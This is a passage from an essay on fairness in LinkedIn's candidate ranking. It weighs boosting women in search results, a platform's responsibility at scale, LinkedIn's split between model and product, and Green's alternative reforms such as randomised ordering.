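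Preferences may also make recruiters doubt the candidates who benefit from them. If recruiters know that a platform moves women up, they may discount every woman on the page. In the earlier list of twelve candidates, a 20% target moved the two women up by only one or two places, but a recruiter can't tell that from the page. Supporters reply that such doubts existed long before any reordering, and that seeing few women in an occupation helps sustain them. Recruiters can also judge a candidate by her profile and, later, an interview. The platform could reduce suspicion by publishing its target and showing how small most of the moves are. How much suspicion there is remains an open question, and LinkedIn's 2018 trial didn't record what recruiters thought of the women.

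### Is this a platform's job?

Fishkin argues that the anti-bottleneck principle applies to every institution whose choices affect which opportunities people can reach. On his view, even a platform that hires nobody has some duty to make up for past barriers.

Scale is the main reason to hold platforms responsible. Suppose ten employers each independently reject half of their applicants. The chance that all ten reject a given applicant is about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same software in the same way, the chance is one in two. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same CV-screening service. A mistaken criterion at one firm excludes people only from that firm, but in shared software it can shut them out of much of an occupation. Platforms therefore have a duty to check their criteria more carefully than a single employer would, even if they owe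 nobody compensation.

A platform's scale is also a reason for restraint in compensating for disadvantage. Roemer proposed that societies decide democratically which circumstances people shouldn't have to answer for. LinkedIn is unelected, and if it sets a target for women in every search, it makes that decision for many countries at once. Fishkin also argues for many sources of authority over opportunities, so that no single institution controls who gets ahead, and a company that decided on its own whom to compensate would have that control. But ranking by score is also an unelected company's choice, since someone there decided that replies to messages should count. The objection therefore supports publishing the rules and letting regulators examine them, whichever ranking the platform uses.

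Platforms also have data only on the end of the long process that leads people into an occupation. LinkedIn can count 20 women in a search but can't tell whether the women who don't appear chose other work, so it is poorly placed to judge how much compensation anyone is due. It can still act earlier in the process by offering courses, suggesting contacts and showing people vacancies, which can help someone enter an occupation without lowering anyone's ranking.

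Finally, the customer makes the hire, and Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues want to pursue equity with "customers who choose to pursue equity goals". This has some merit because an employer knows its own history, answers for its decisions in court, and can explain them to the people it rejects. But the employers who volunteer are probably not the ones that exclude women most, and the French trial of anonymous CVs had the same problem. LinkedIn also hasn't always left the decision to customers, since it introduced its reordering for all Recruiter users.

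Responsibility can depend on who controlled the choice. If a recruiter sees 16 men and four women and contacts only men, the employer is responsible. If the page shows 20 men because the model underrates women, the platform is responsible, since the recruiter had no women to choose from.

### Does LinkedIn's division of labour hold up?

LinkedIn's framework assigns equal treatment to the model and equity to the product, with good reason. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues warn that models change over time and may not be properly maintained, and that a product's legal and social context also changes. A preference hidden in a model could therefore outlast the reason for it.

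The division is weaker as a moral argument, because it assumes that an accurate model does no wrong by itself. On Hellman's principle, a model can compound an injustice by using an accurate signal, and adding a product feature later doesn't change why the woman with the career gap ranked low. The framework already requires engineers to remove signals they can't justify, even if predictions get worse, and relevance to the task is one way to justify a signal. At this step, LinkedIn could also ask whether a signal predicts well because of an earlier wrong. Engineers couldn't answer that alone, but the framework already relies on knowledge of the field for questions about relevance that engineers can't settle themselves.

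The other, practical weakness is that if product teams don't act on equity, only formal equality of opportunity remains, and the women whom Rawls and Roemer worry about are no better off. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that equal treatment may even harm underrepresented groups. Their defence depends on someone doing the equity work, so LinkedIn needs to name who is responsible for it.

### Changing the decision and its stakes

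Green thinks debates about metrics start too late. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness because it judges a decision in isolation from the conditions around it, which forces a choice between metrics that can't all be satisfied at once. He proposes two other kinds of reform: reducing the inequalities that feed into a decision, and reducing the harm to people it goes against.

In hiring, reducing earlier inequalities could mean paid training, courses for people returning to work, and fewer unnecessary requirements. If the same share of women and men were qualified, accurate scores would no longer conflict with equal error rates.

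Reducing the harm would mean making it matter less whether someone reaches the first page. Jain and colleagues suggest adding some randomness. Suppose ten candidates clearly belong on a page of 20, and 20 others with nearly equal scores compete for the remaining ten places. A fixed order shows the same ten of them in every such search, while a random draw gives each of the 20 an even chance every time, regardless of gender. Friedler and colleagues found that the cut-off in any yes-or-no decision always separates some people who are almost identical, and a draw eases that problem too. But it won't help women much if few of them are among the 20. It would also make candidates' positions less steady, which is a concern because outside auditors have already found that women drop off LinkedIn's first page more often than men.

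Green's proposals suit a platform less well than they suit a government. Green writes mainly about public decisions, such as whether to detain someone before trial. A government can fund schools or detain fewer people, but LinkedIn can do little about schools and can't create a second job for the runner-up. Training also takes years, and the recruiter searching today still needs the 100 people ranked.

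The proposals are more useful for deciding where a platform should put its effort. Reordering helps only women already on the list, while dropping the unnecessary degree requirement brings in others without asking anyone's gender. A platform can make that kind of change without deciding how much compensation women are due.
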